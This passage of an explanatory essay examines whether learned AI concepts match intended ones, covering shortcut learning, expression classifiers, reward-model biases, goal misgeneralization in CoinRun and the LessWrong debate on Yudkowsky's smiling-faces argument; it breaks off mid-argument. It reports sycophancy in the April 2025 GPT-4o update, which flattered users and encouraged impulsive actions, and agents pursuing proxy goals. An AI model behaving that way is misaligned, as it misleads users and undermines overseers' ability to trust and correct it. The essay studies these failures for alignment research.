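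Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Every image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, but a tenth of the labels were wrong. When he trained a network until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny alteration to almost any test image changed its answer. When he stopped training early, the network was robust. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels. Similarly, a network can keep using a shortcut by memorising noise in the training examples that contradict it.

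Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that some adversarial examples come from bugs and others from features that help with ordinary photographs. They had meant only that removing the bugs would not remove every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the first kind "adversarial bugs". The "real patterns" view therefore explains only some of a network's odd behaviour.

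A real pattern can still be a shortcut. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. A network trained only on non-robust features scored 59.2% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%. They then compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which discourages a network from using non-robust features by training it on images altered to mislead it, paired with the correct answers. The comparison included test images altered with noise, blur, compression or similar changes.

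| | Ordinary test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples, adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial training | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The fragile features raised accuracy on the ordinary test and lowered it when conditions changed, as shortcuts do. Pneumonia X-rays were an exception. The changes were also artificial, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen at another hospital. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether such features also mislead networks on unaltered photographs.

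### Signal, noise or artefact

Both sides of the debate over bugs and features assume that a pattern is either random noise or a real property of the things in the picture. Buckner adds a third possibility, the *artefact*, which is a useful pattern produced partly by the method of observation. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light is coming from, but it is not an object in the scene. The fragile features might also be artefacts, useful for prediction but partly produced by how networks process images.

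Shortcuts might also be real properties that people cannot perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to people. Those contrasts are real even though people miss them.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions, yet people expect emeralds to stay green. This is another form of the underdetermination claim. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting human habits only as far as they work. A network that detects different similarities might find other patterns that predict as well or better, for instance in how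 proteins fold.

He proposes three ways to identify artefacts: find out which part of the method produces a pattern, check whether different methods find the same pattern, and test whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks of different designs, which suggests that the pattern doesn't belong to one design. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns transfer badly between ways of learning. They made pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them with and without labels. With non-robust features, training with labels reached 65% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images,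 reached 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%.

By Buckner's test, this makes the fragile features look more like artefacts of learning from labels. But he adds that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. A film director, for example, may want the lens flare. For the mismatch claim, the relevant purpose is the labellers' purpose. A pattern could be a real property of cats that only networks can detect and still not be what the labellers meant by "cat".

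### How much a network accepts as a cat

Adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied images much further from photographs in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they considered the set of all possible images that a network places in that class with more than 90% probability. To sample the set for "cat", they started with random static, adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", and stopped when it passed 90%.

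They then measured in how many directions the samples vary. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along the main directions, the *participation ratio* is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure of variation equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if the variation is equal in every direction. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network that classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly, and about 10 for natural photographs of a class. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than static does, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

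A second estimate, based on the distances between nearby samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compare 3,060 with 20 in their summary, but these numbers come from different measures. The gap is large by both measures. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that the network accepts exponentially more images than people would.

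CLIP showed a similar gap, despite its broader training data. With tiny images, its participation ratio for "a photo of a cat" was 2,650, compared with 10 for photographs. At full size, the ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528 for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image only if it matched the phrase twice as strongly as real photographs usually match a simple description, so the set of counted images leaves out most real photographs of bedrooms.

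Nearly all the sampled images look like static, and no camera would produce them, so the measure doesn't track how often a network errs on photographs. The comparison also overstates the gap somewhat, because people would accept drawings and grainy pictures as cats, and the natural image sets contain neither. Some of the spread in the samples also comes from starting every search from static. But the network confidently classified static as a cat almost wherever the search began, which people would not do.

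These images are also hard to explain as real patterns that people overlook. The training set contains no static, so the network is applying a rule far outside the data it learned from. It can classify almost every photograph as its makers would and still classify most possible images differently.

Adversarial training reduced the gap. Across 18 networks, those that better resisted adversarial examples had lower-dimensional sets. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250. But for a few classes with especially low ratios, such as deer at 80, some samples started to look like the right animal.

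### Changes that people see too

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found stronger signs that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to find small changes to photographs, then asked people to sort the changed photographs into nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. They measured the size of each change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. The largest changes in the main tests measured 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 do not affect what people see.

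Changes found with the ordinary network hardly affected people, but after changes found with a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, but longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. People still needed changes about twice as large as the networks did for the same effect.

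Zack M. Davis, in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, took this as a clue that the gap may be closable. An ordinary classifier may have learned what he calls a "squiggly alien set" that includes obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. But if the smallest change that makes the network classify a photograph of a dog as a bird also makes people see a bird, the network's boundary between dogs and birds must be close to people's, at least near that photograph. This bears on a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Davis leaned cautiously towards the more hopeful side. He also warned that a function that is right on nearly all natural inputs isn't safe to use for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

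A commenter under the essay objected that adversarial training requires someone to specify which changes the adversary may make. It also assumes that the right label stays the same under all of those changes. That assumption is reasonable for faint changes to a photograph, but it does not determine the right label for a picture far from any labelled example.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to find pictures that one robust classifier confidently put in one category, such as lion, and another put in a different one, such as race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. On pictures made to divide them from another classifier, the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. A person's choice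 matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture at least 85% of the time.

The average of the four scores had to be 50%, because on every picture a person agreed with one classifier and disagreed with the other. In simulations, a single classifier whose judgements matched people's would still have scored about 86%, but none of the four came close. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often.

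The two experiments are compatible. Gaziv and colleagues stayed fairly close to real photographs, where adversarial training most influences the answer. Reznik and colleagues searched further from them, reaching pictures that people could still classify consistently but for which the training had set no answer.

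## What happens when the learned target is human happiness or approval?

People can check a classifier's answer about a cat by looking at the picture. Happiness is harder to check because an observer sees only its signs. Hibbard's 2001 design would have trained a machine on those signs and then used its judgements as a reward, which could go wrong in two ways. The machine might rely on the wrong cue, as the horse classifier did with the source tag (the mismatch claim). Or it might learn exactly what people take for happiness, or exactly what they approve of, and that might still be the wrong thing to maximise (the proxy claim).

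### How well a smile indicates happiness

Many people believe that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this belief. Its main figures come from an analysis that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected expression in 19% of emotional events, and the averages for single emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. The strength of the expression correlated with the measured emotion at 0.32 on average, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

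Smiles are an imperfect measure of happiness, as studies of winning judo fighters show. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Psychologists have often taken this smile as a sign of real happiness, but whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted it better than how happy the fighter reported being. People can also produce it deliberately, and they often use it to show friendliness or submission. Most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion, which is the most important figure for a machine rewarded for smiles.

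*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found similarly weak links. The average effect size for the co-occurrence of an emotion and its full predicted expression was 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The paper concluded that the classic emotions do not reliably produce their expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. It also objected that the main analysis of happiness had left out studies of amusement. The two papers disagree mostly about what counts as reliable. Smiles and happiness are related, but a machine that judged happiness from smiles alone would often be wrong about a particular person.

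A reward based on thousands of faces would be more accurate than one based on a single face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average reaction to a video predicted the average reported experience very accurately, although individuals varied a great deal. But averaging only cancels errors that vary from person to person. If a machine found a way to produce smiles that had nothing to do with happiness, the errors would all overstate happiness, and averaging would not remove them.

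Smiles also indicate some pleasant feelings better than others. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to retell events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Participants chose the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely, and software coded their facial movements. Smiling was distinctive of eight emotions, including elation and positive surprise. Nine emotions had other distinctive movements, such as a turn of the head for interest and a raised chin for determination, and five had none. The analysis adjusts for how common each movement is overall, so people may still have smiled while describing the other 14. Even so, a machine rewarded for smiles would probably favour elation over interest or admiration.

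Hibbard also listed voices and body language, and Barrett and colleagues give some support for including them. In most studies where a face conflicts with a posture or a situation, people judge the emotion mainly by the context. But adding these signs does not provide a true label for happiness. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of emotion that researchers compare with faces depends partly on the judgement of the person, an observer or the experimenter.

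### Shortcuts in recognising expressions

Programs that classify facial expressions are the existing systems most similar to Hibbard's recogniser. Many learn from AffectNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Annotators labelled nearly 300,000 of these photographs by looking at the faces, so even a program that matched the labels perfectly would have learned how a face looks to an observer rather than what the person felt.

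Some of the people in the photographs were probably not feeling the emotion in the label. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 381 of the labelled photographs, with equal numbers for each emotion, and judged 46.5% of them to be posed. Their criteria included recognisable film actors, plain studio backgrounds and smiles without raised cheeks. The figure is rough because people can raise their cheeks on purpose.

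Classifiers trained on such photographs also rely on cues unrelated to expression. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) used software to estimate that women make up 60% of the "happy" faces in AffectNet but only 28% of the "angry" ones. To test whether a network would use gender as a cue, they balanced the genders in every class, then removed women from every class in one version and from only a single class, such as "happy", in the other.

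Neither version gives the network a labelled example of a happy woman. The network recognised happy women about as well as happy men when women were missing from every class, but when they were missing only from "happy", its recognition rate for happy faces was up to about 60 percentage points lower for women than for men. The network could evidently learn to recognise women's smiles from men's, but failed to do so when the women in the other classes made gender a useful cue for ruling out "happy". Milder imbalances had smaller effects, but the researchers found no level that was clearly safe.

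Other cues come from the face itself. According to *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (2025), smile detectors often associate arched eyebrows with smiling and falsely detect smiles more often for women. In *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding* (2024), a model that detects facial movements used the person's identity as a shortcut. Training that discouraged this raised the model's F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, only from 65.45% to 66.66%, so the shortcut did little harm on that test.

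*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows what a shortcut looks like in a smile classifier. The misleading cue is a watermark, much like the written word in HappyFaces. The study used a program that makes small, realistic changes to a picture until the classifier's answer switches to "smiling". In one picture the program turned up the mouth, but in another it left the mouth alone and made the watermark more opaque.

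The newest evidence comes from *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026), which tested five expression classifiers, trained almost entirely on adults, on photographs and videos of children. On the largest set of photographs, the five together classified 69% of closed-mouth faces correctly and 46% of open-mouth ones. Adjusting for the different mixes of expressions in the two groups still left a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points. In 65% of the errors on open-mouth faces, the classifier labeled the expression as surprise. The further a child's jaw had dropped, the more classifiers gave that label.

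The classifiers already contained much of the necessary information, as the Waterbirds networks did. When Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last layer on some of the children, accuracy on other children rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. Photographs of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the gain. But the correction was specific to one set of people and one way of photographing them. A layer trained on three collections of children's faces brought little or no improvement on a fourth, and it made two of the five classifiers worse.

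Most of these photographs show posed or prompted expressions. All five classifiers performed close to chance on videos of children reacting spontaneously. In one of the two video collections, happiness was the only state they detected appreciably better than chance. Hibbard's machines would have had to learn from such spontaneous behaviour.

These are all failures of the recogniser. Gender, eyebrows, identity and a dropped jaw are wrong cues even for matching the annotators' labels, and better data or a new last layer can correct at least some of these errors. Neither would fix cases where an unhappy person smiles and the annotators correctly label it a smile.

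### Reward models

Modern language models learn partly from a reward that another program has learned from people, which makes their training much closer to Hibbard's plan than a photo classifier is. The program that issues the reward is called a *reward model*. In the usual method, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer x a score r(x), and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, converts the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

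P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. With equal scores, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the logistic loss from the two-weight model of Waterbirds, except that the margin is now the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. Any feature that preferred answers tend to have more of can gain weight, as the background did in that model.

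Developers then use the scores to train the language model by *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Hibbard's design had the same two stages, but his recogniser would have had to infer happiness from faces and voices, whereas raters say what they prefer. Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, which makes this method closer to Hibbard's 2004 design than to the hard-wired one.

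A reward model can correctly predict how raters choose between the answers they were shown and still fail on other answers. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters pick the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. The scores that best fit these choices differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the longer answer. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, another 500 words add 2.03, which is as large as the difference between two answers when people prefer one of them 88% of the time. But the raters never saw answers with 500 extra words and might well dislike them.

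### Length and agreement

Something like this happens in practice. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that the preferred answers in the comparison data are longer on average, and that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies an existing slight preference for length.

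It is harder to decide whether length is the wrong cue or part of what raters approve of. One test is to remove its influence and see whether the reward model then agrees with people more or less. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts from 2025, one that balanced the lengths in the data and one that separated length from quality inside the model. Both weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall agreement with human choices. On requests where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Some of the model's preference for length therefore matched what the raters preferred.

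Corrections can also fail to reduce the bias they target. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, before and after a correction meant to reduce the influence of length. For one model based on Llama, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. For another, it rose from 0.296 to 0.305, a change within the margin of error. RewardBench 2 differed from the data used to develop the correction. Some correlation is also expected if longer answers are sometimes better, so the figures don't show how much of it is bias.

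Whether reward models favour longer or shorter answers depends on the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that, in mathematics, ordinary reward models scored longer answers markedly lower in a comparison limited to answers that the data marked as preferred. The models seem to have penalised length itself, which looks more like learning a wrong cue than learning what people approve of.

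Training can favor longer answers even without a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 experiment that graded answers against written checklists. Items that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Items that rewarded leaving something out showed no such link with length. Answers grew longer during training because the target itself, the checklists, rewarded length.

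Agreement with the user, known as *sycophancy*, is a more serious case because it can conflict with the truth. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that models trained with human feedback give sycophantic answers, and that models of human preference encourage such answers. If raters prefer to hear that they are right, a reward model that favours agreement has correctly learned what they approve of. In that case, a more accurate model of the raters' immediate approval would not help, because that approval is the wrong target.

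One proposed remedy, *Selective Tie Learning*, uses pairs of answers labelled as equally good, which can teach a reward model that a difference in length or tone should not change the score. It chooses the pairs that most affect the model's reliance on such features. Like the balanced images for Waterbirds, these labels supply information that the ordinary comparisons lack. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can recover the features that reflect intended preferences even when nobody has recorded the spurious ones. The proof relies on assumptions about how the features produce the text and the preferences, so it doesn't contradict the finding that one dataset can fit two different intended rules.

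Removing one bias at a time may also fail. A reward model usually relies on several spurious features that each carry some information about quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one redirects the language model towards the others. Li and colleagues found the same with image classifiers they trained to ignore a single shortcut.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

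OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

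None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's other automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

The best evidence about what went wrong is the trial with users, who seem to have liked the model. If it had learned a false cue for approval, they should have liked it less than the reward signal predicted. The model had instead become better at winning approval, and approval in the moment was the wrong target. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), fits this reading. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT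 changes over time.

The case is limited evidence for the proxy claim. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. It also noticed the problem and began to reverse the update after about three days, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the machine is too powerful to correct by the time the problem appears.

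### The coin at the end of the level

A machine can also learn the wrong goal from an entirely correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent, the program playing the game, received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

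Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the underdetermination claim applies to rewards as well as labels. The agent picked up the wrong cue even though there were no raters whose approval it could have learned to seek.

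Two parts of the same system learned different wrong cues. Agents of this kind include a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall where the coin used to be, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. The agent had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, although both were trained on the same reward in the same levels.

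When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

Exceptions were less effective on Waterbirds, where the ordinary network still made many errors on birds with the wrong background. This may be partly because Waterbirds has fewer exceptions. It has 56 waterbirds on land, while 2% of the 100,000 training levels in a later version of the CoinRun experiment would be 2,000. A whole level is also harder to memorise than a single image.

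Variety did not work as quickly in every game. In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the designers meant "line" rather than "yellow", but nothing in the training mazes distinguished the two.

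*CoinRun* (2023) reports a solution that needs no further rewards. An agent called ACE first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then trained on levels with the coin elsewhere, without being told whether it had earned a reward, and learned to go for the coin. It still needed this second set of levels, which presented situations that the original training levels did not contain.

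## Do the findings support the smiling-faces argument?

People who disagree about the smiling-faces argument mostly accept the experiments on shortcuts. They disagree about what follows for machines far more capable than a photo classifier, and about what Yudkowsky claimed in 2008. Much of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of his blog posts. The debate often involves staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

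### Counting the rules that fit

The critics accept the underdetermination claim, but they don't think the number of concepts that fit the examples is a reason to expect a network to learn the wrong one. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called the counting arguments implicit in *Magical Categories* "evidently, wrong—or at least irrelevant", because he thought they were too pessimistic about inductive bias. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued similarly in a 2024 essay. Of the rules that fit a training set, far more fail on new pictures than succeed, so counting would imply that neural networks never generalise, but they do.

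However, Yudkowsky used the count mainly to show that what a system learns depends almost entirely on its inductive bias. The objection does more damage to later versions of the argument. In 2025 he and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a discussion that followed, a MIRI employee compared training to drawing a shape that must fit between a few lines, when many strange shapes fit as well as the intended one. He also gave the example of tigers, whose prey can hardly tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage has left them bright orange to human eyes. Similarly, training might shape an AI only in the ways that somebody tests.

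A critic answered that the shapes are not equally likely because gradient descent favours simple functions, so anyone who expects a bad result has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be a bad one. Another MIRI employee replied that a function can be simple for a network and still look strange to people, and that nobody knows how to choose data for which the simplest function is the intended one. The critic also thought advanced AI was very dangerous, but wanted the explanation to focus on the choice of data.

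The shortcut experiments support a version of the mismatch claim that does not depend on counting. Training favours rules that are easy for the network, and in Waterbirds and several other cases the easy rule was the wrong one. The experiments don't show how often this would happen with a concept like happiness. Belrose says she does not define simplicity as the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and she is still working out in what sense networks prefer simple functions. Until someone has a good measure of simplicity, neither side can calculate which concept of a smile a large network would find simplest.

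The number of candidates matters less than the choice of examples. In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky guessed that specifying what people want takes more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, and used 13,333 as an example. The chance of guessing that many bits correctly is 1 in 2^13333. But a yes-or-no answer can supply one bit, so 13,333 well-chosen answers could be enough, and he allowed that supplying the information might be that easy. An answer supplies a full bit only if it rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Another photograph of an ordinary smile supplies almost no information, because it fits both "human smile" and "anything smile-shaped".

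### Faces with noses

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this only shows what happens when a component is missing. She argued that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. She showed eight generated faces without picking the best ones, and reported that almost none on the same website were obviously abnormal. In her view, a child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a program that learns from many examples makes smaller errors.

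Grace therefore asks how close a machine's values must be to the intended ones to be acceptable. People's values differ, so having a machine in charge whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than having other people in charge. She expects more data to narrow the gap between learned and intended values, unless training produces a machine that only pretends to have the intended values. She also says she cannot describe a value system that would be disastrous yet close enough to a human one for training to produce it.

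Her comparison is good evidence that learners don't drop important components at random, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. Nearly every photograph of a face includes a nose, so training penalises a generator that leaves it out. A shortcut often relies on something that the training examples rarely or never separate from the intended feature. A generator trained on the PASCAL VOC horse photographs would probably reproduce the source tags along with the horses.

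How far apart two concepts are also depends on the cases used to compare them. "Smile" and "anything smile-shaped" would still differ just as much on the molecular smileys if more photographs of ordinary smiles were added. *Magical Categories* had also allowed for accurate faces, giving "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" as another thing that a machine might wrongly count as a smile.

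Soares objected that face generators don't search for the most face-like image possible, and wrote, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* likewise argues that a strong search for the highest-scoring image would end up far from the training data. So searching hard for whatever a learned concept scores highest is a source of error in addition to any shortcut.

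The machine Hibbard proposed in 2001 would have taken its reward from a recogniser. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for pictures that classifiers confidently accepted, nearly all the pictures they found looked like static. One reply to the smiling-faces argument is that a face generator still draws an ordinary face when all its random inputs are set to zero, the most typical value, but that result concerns generators rather than recognisers.

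Another commenter pointed out that people are excellent at recognising faces but not at recognising good outcomes. Anyone can see when a face is missing its nose. If people label plans or possible futures as good or bad, some of the labels will be wrong, and a program that learns from them accurately will learn the mistakes too.

### Squiggles and computing power

The dispute over the size claim became more specific in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. Commenting on a summary of Paul Christiano's research, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "weird squiggles" in functions learned by gradient descent, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but get a label that people would think wrong. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people tried to build artificial general intelligence.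 He added that a realistic increase in computing power would not be enough to remove them.

Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify all slightly altered photographs than to correctly classify most photographs. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

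Christiano's prediction conflicts with the 2018 version of the size claim, which was about supervised learning by gradient descent in general. It is compatible with the 2006 version, which concerned a larger network trained on the same examples, because adversarial training gives the network new labelled examples.

An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, also described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, shows how a squiggle can remain after training and testing on a huge amount of ordinary data. They trained a network on a million points to tell whether each lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million new points, yet its boundary was badly wrong in most directions, so it would have misclassified some points on each sphere.

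A short calculation explains how this is possible. The network's boundary was a stretched sphere, which can be written as

a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + aₙxₙ² = 1,

where the x values are a point's coordinates and the a values are what the network learns. A point counts as belonging to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. To be right everywhere, every a must lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. But on a random point of the inner sphere, the squared coordinates are all small and add up to 1, so the sum is close to the average of the a values. On the outer sphere it is close to 1.69 times that average.

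Suppose half the a values are 0.4 and half are 1.2. Their average is 0.8, so random inner points give sums near 0.8 and random outer points give sums near 1.35, and the network classifies nearly all of them correctly. But the inner point that lies exactly along a direction with a = 1.2 gives a sum of 1.2 and is misclassified. A deliberate search would find that point easily, though random testing would almost never find it.

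Adversarial training makes this kind of search part of training, and it has had some success. For one network trained this way on handwritten digits, changes that altered its answer also altered what people saw. For example, removing part of the loop of a 9 made it a 7 or a 4. This result and those of Gaziv and colleagues support Christiano's prediction for pictures close to the training data. The less favourable results of Reznik and colleagues concern pictures further away, which his prediction did not cover.

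Adversarial training is harder to apply to values. A situation that differs slightly from a good one isn't always good, so somebody would have to judge each variation. A commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that this would be slow and expensive, and that people's judgements may have squiggles too, as the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest. Another commenter replied that nobody's visual system copes with entirely new kinds of input by itself, and that people manage by experimenting and talking to one another. If so, it may be unfair to expect a classifier to get such cases right on its own.

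*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) is more optimistic about scale in general, noting that deep-learning systems have repeatedly improved through scaling "of either the data or the model". But that point is about ability and includes scaling the data, while the size claim is only about enlarging the model. In matched comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, larger models were better at recognising objects but not reliably better at resisting misleading cues.

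### Asking about the molecular smiley

Turner also bet that a language model would classify the molecular smiley correctly, and reported that it did in his test. He argued that this counts against *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea that "simple little words" could carry everything an AI needs to know. The post joked about a neural network that would learn to win at chess from sequences of winning and losing moves. Neural networks now play excellent chess. Even in Go, a harder game for computers, a DeepMind network that chose its moves without looking ahead won 85% of its games against a strong open-source program. But game labels are always right because the winner is undisputed, unlike labels for happiness.

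One reply to Turner was that developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, so Yudkowsky would have predicted a sensible answer about the smiley. Turner's defenders answered that "what people rate highly" is a complicated category based on human values. They argued that if such categories were as hard to learn as the post suggests, the model should have learned something slightly different and answered strangely in unfamiliar situations. Others objected that failing to learn what people rate highly would be a failure of ability, and that Yudkowsky had never predicted such a failure in an advanced machine.

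The test is weak evidence about the novel-cases claim. The molecular smiley is not a novel case for a language model trained on web text, because people have been writing about it online since 2006. It is also an easy example, since nobody thinks it should count. A better test would use a case that people have not discussed, but then there might be no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

It does, however, weaken Yudkowsky's 2006 argument that the smiley would come up only when it was too late to correct the machine. People can now describe such a case to a model long before any machine could bring it about, see how the model classifies it, and retrain the model if the answer is wrong. This works only for cases that somebody thinks of, or that a program generates and a person checks.

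### Knowing and wanting

A correct answer shows that a model can apply the concept, but not that the concept determines what the model would do. Suppose a machine can either tell a joke, which makes one person smile happily, or build a thousand molecular smiley faces, and it predicts the results of both actions perfectly.

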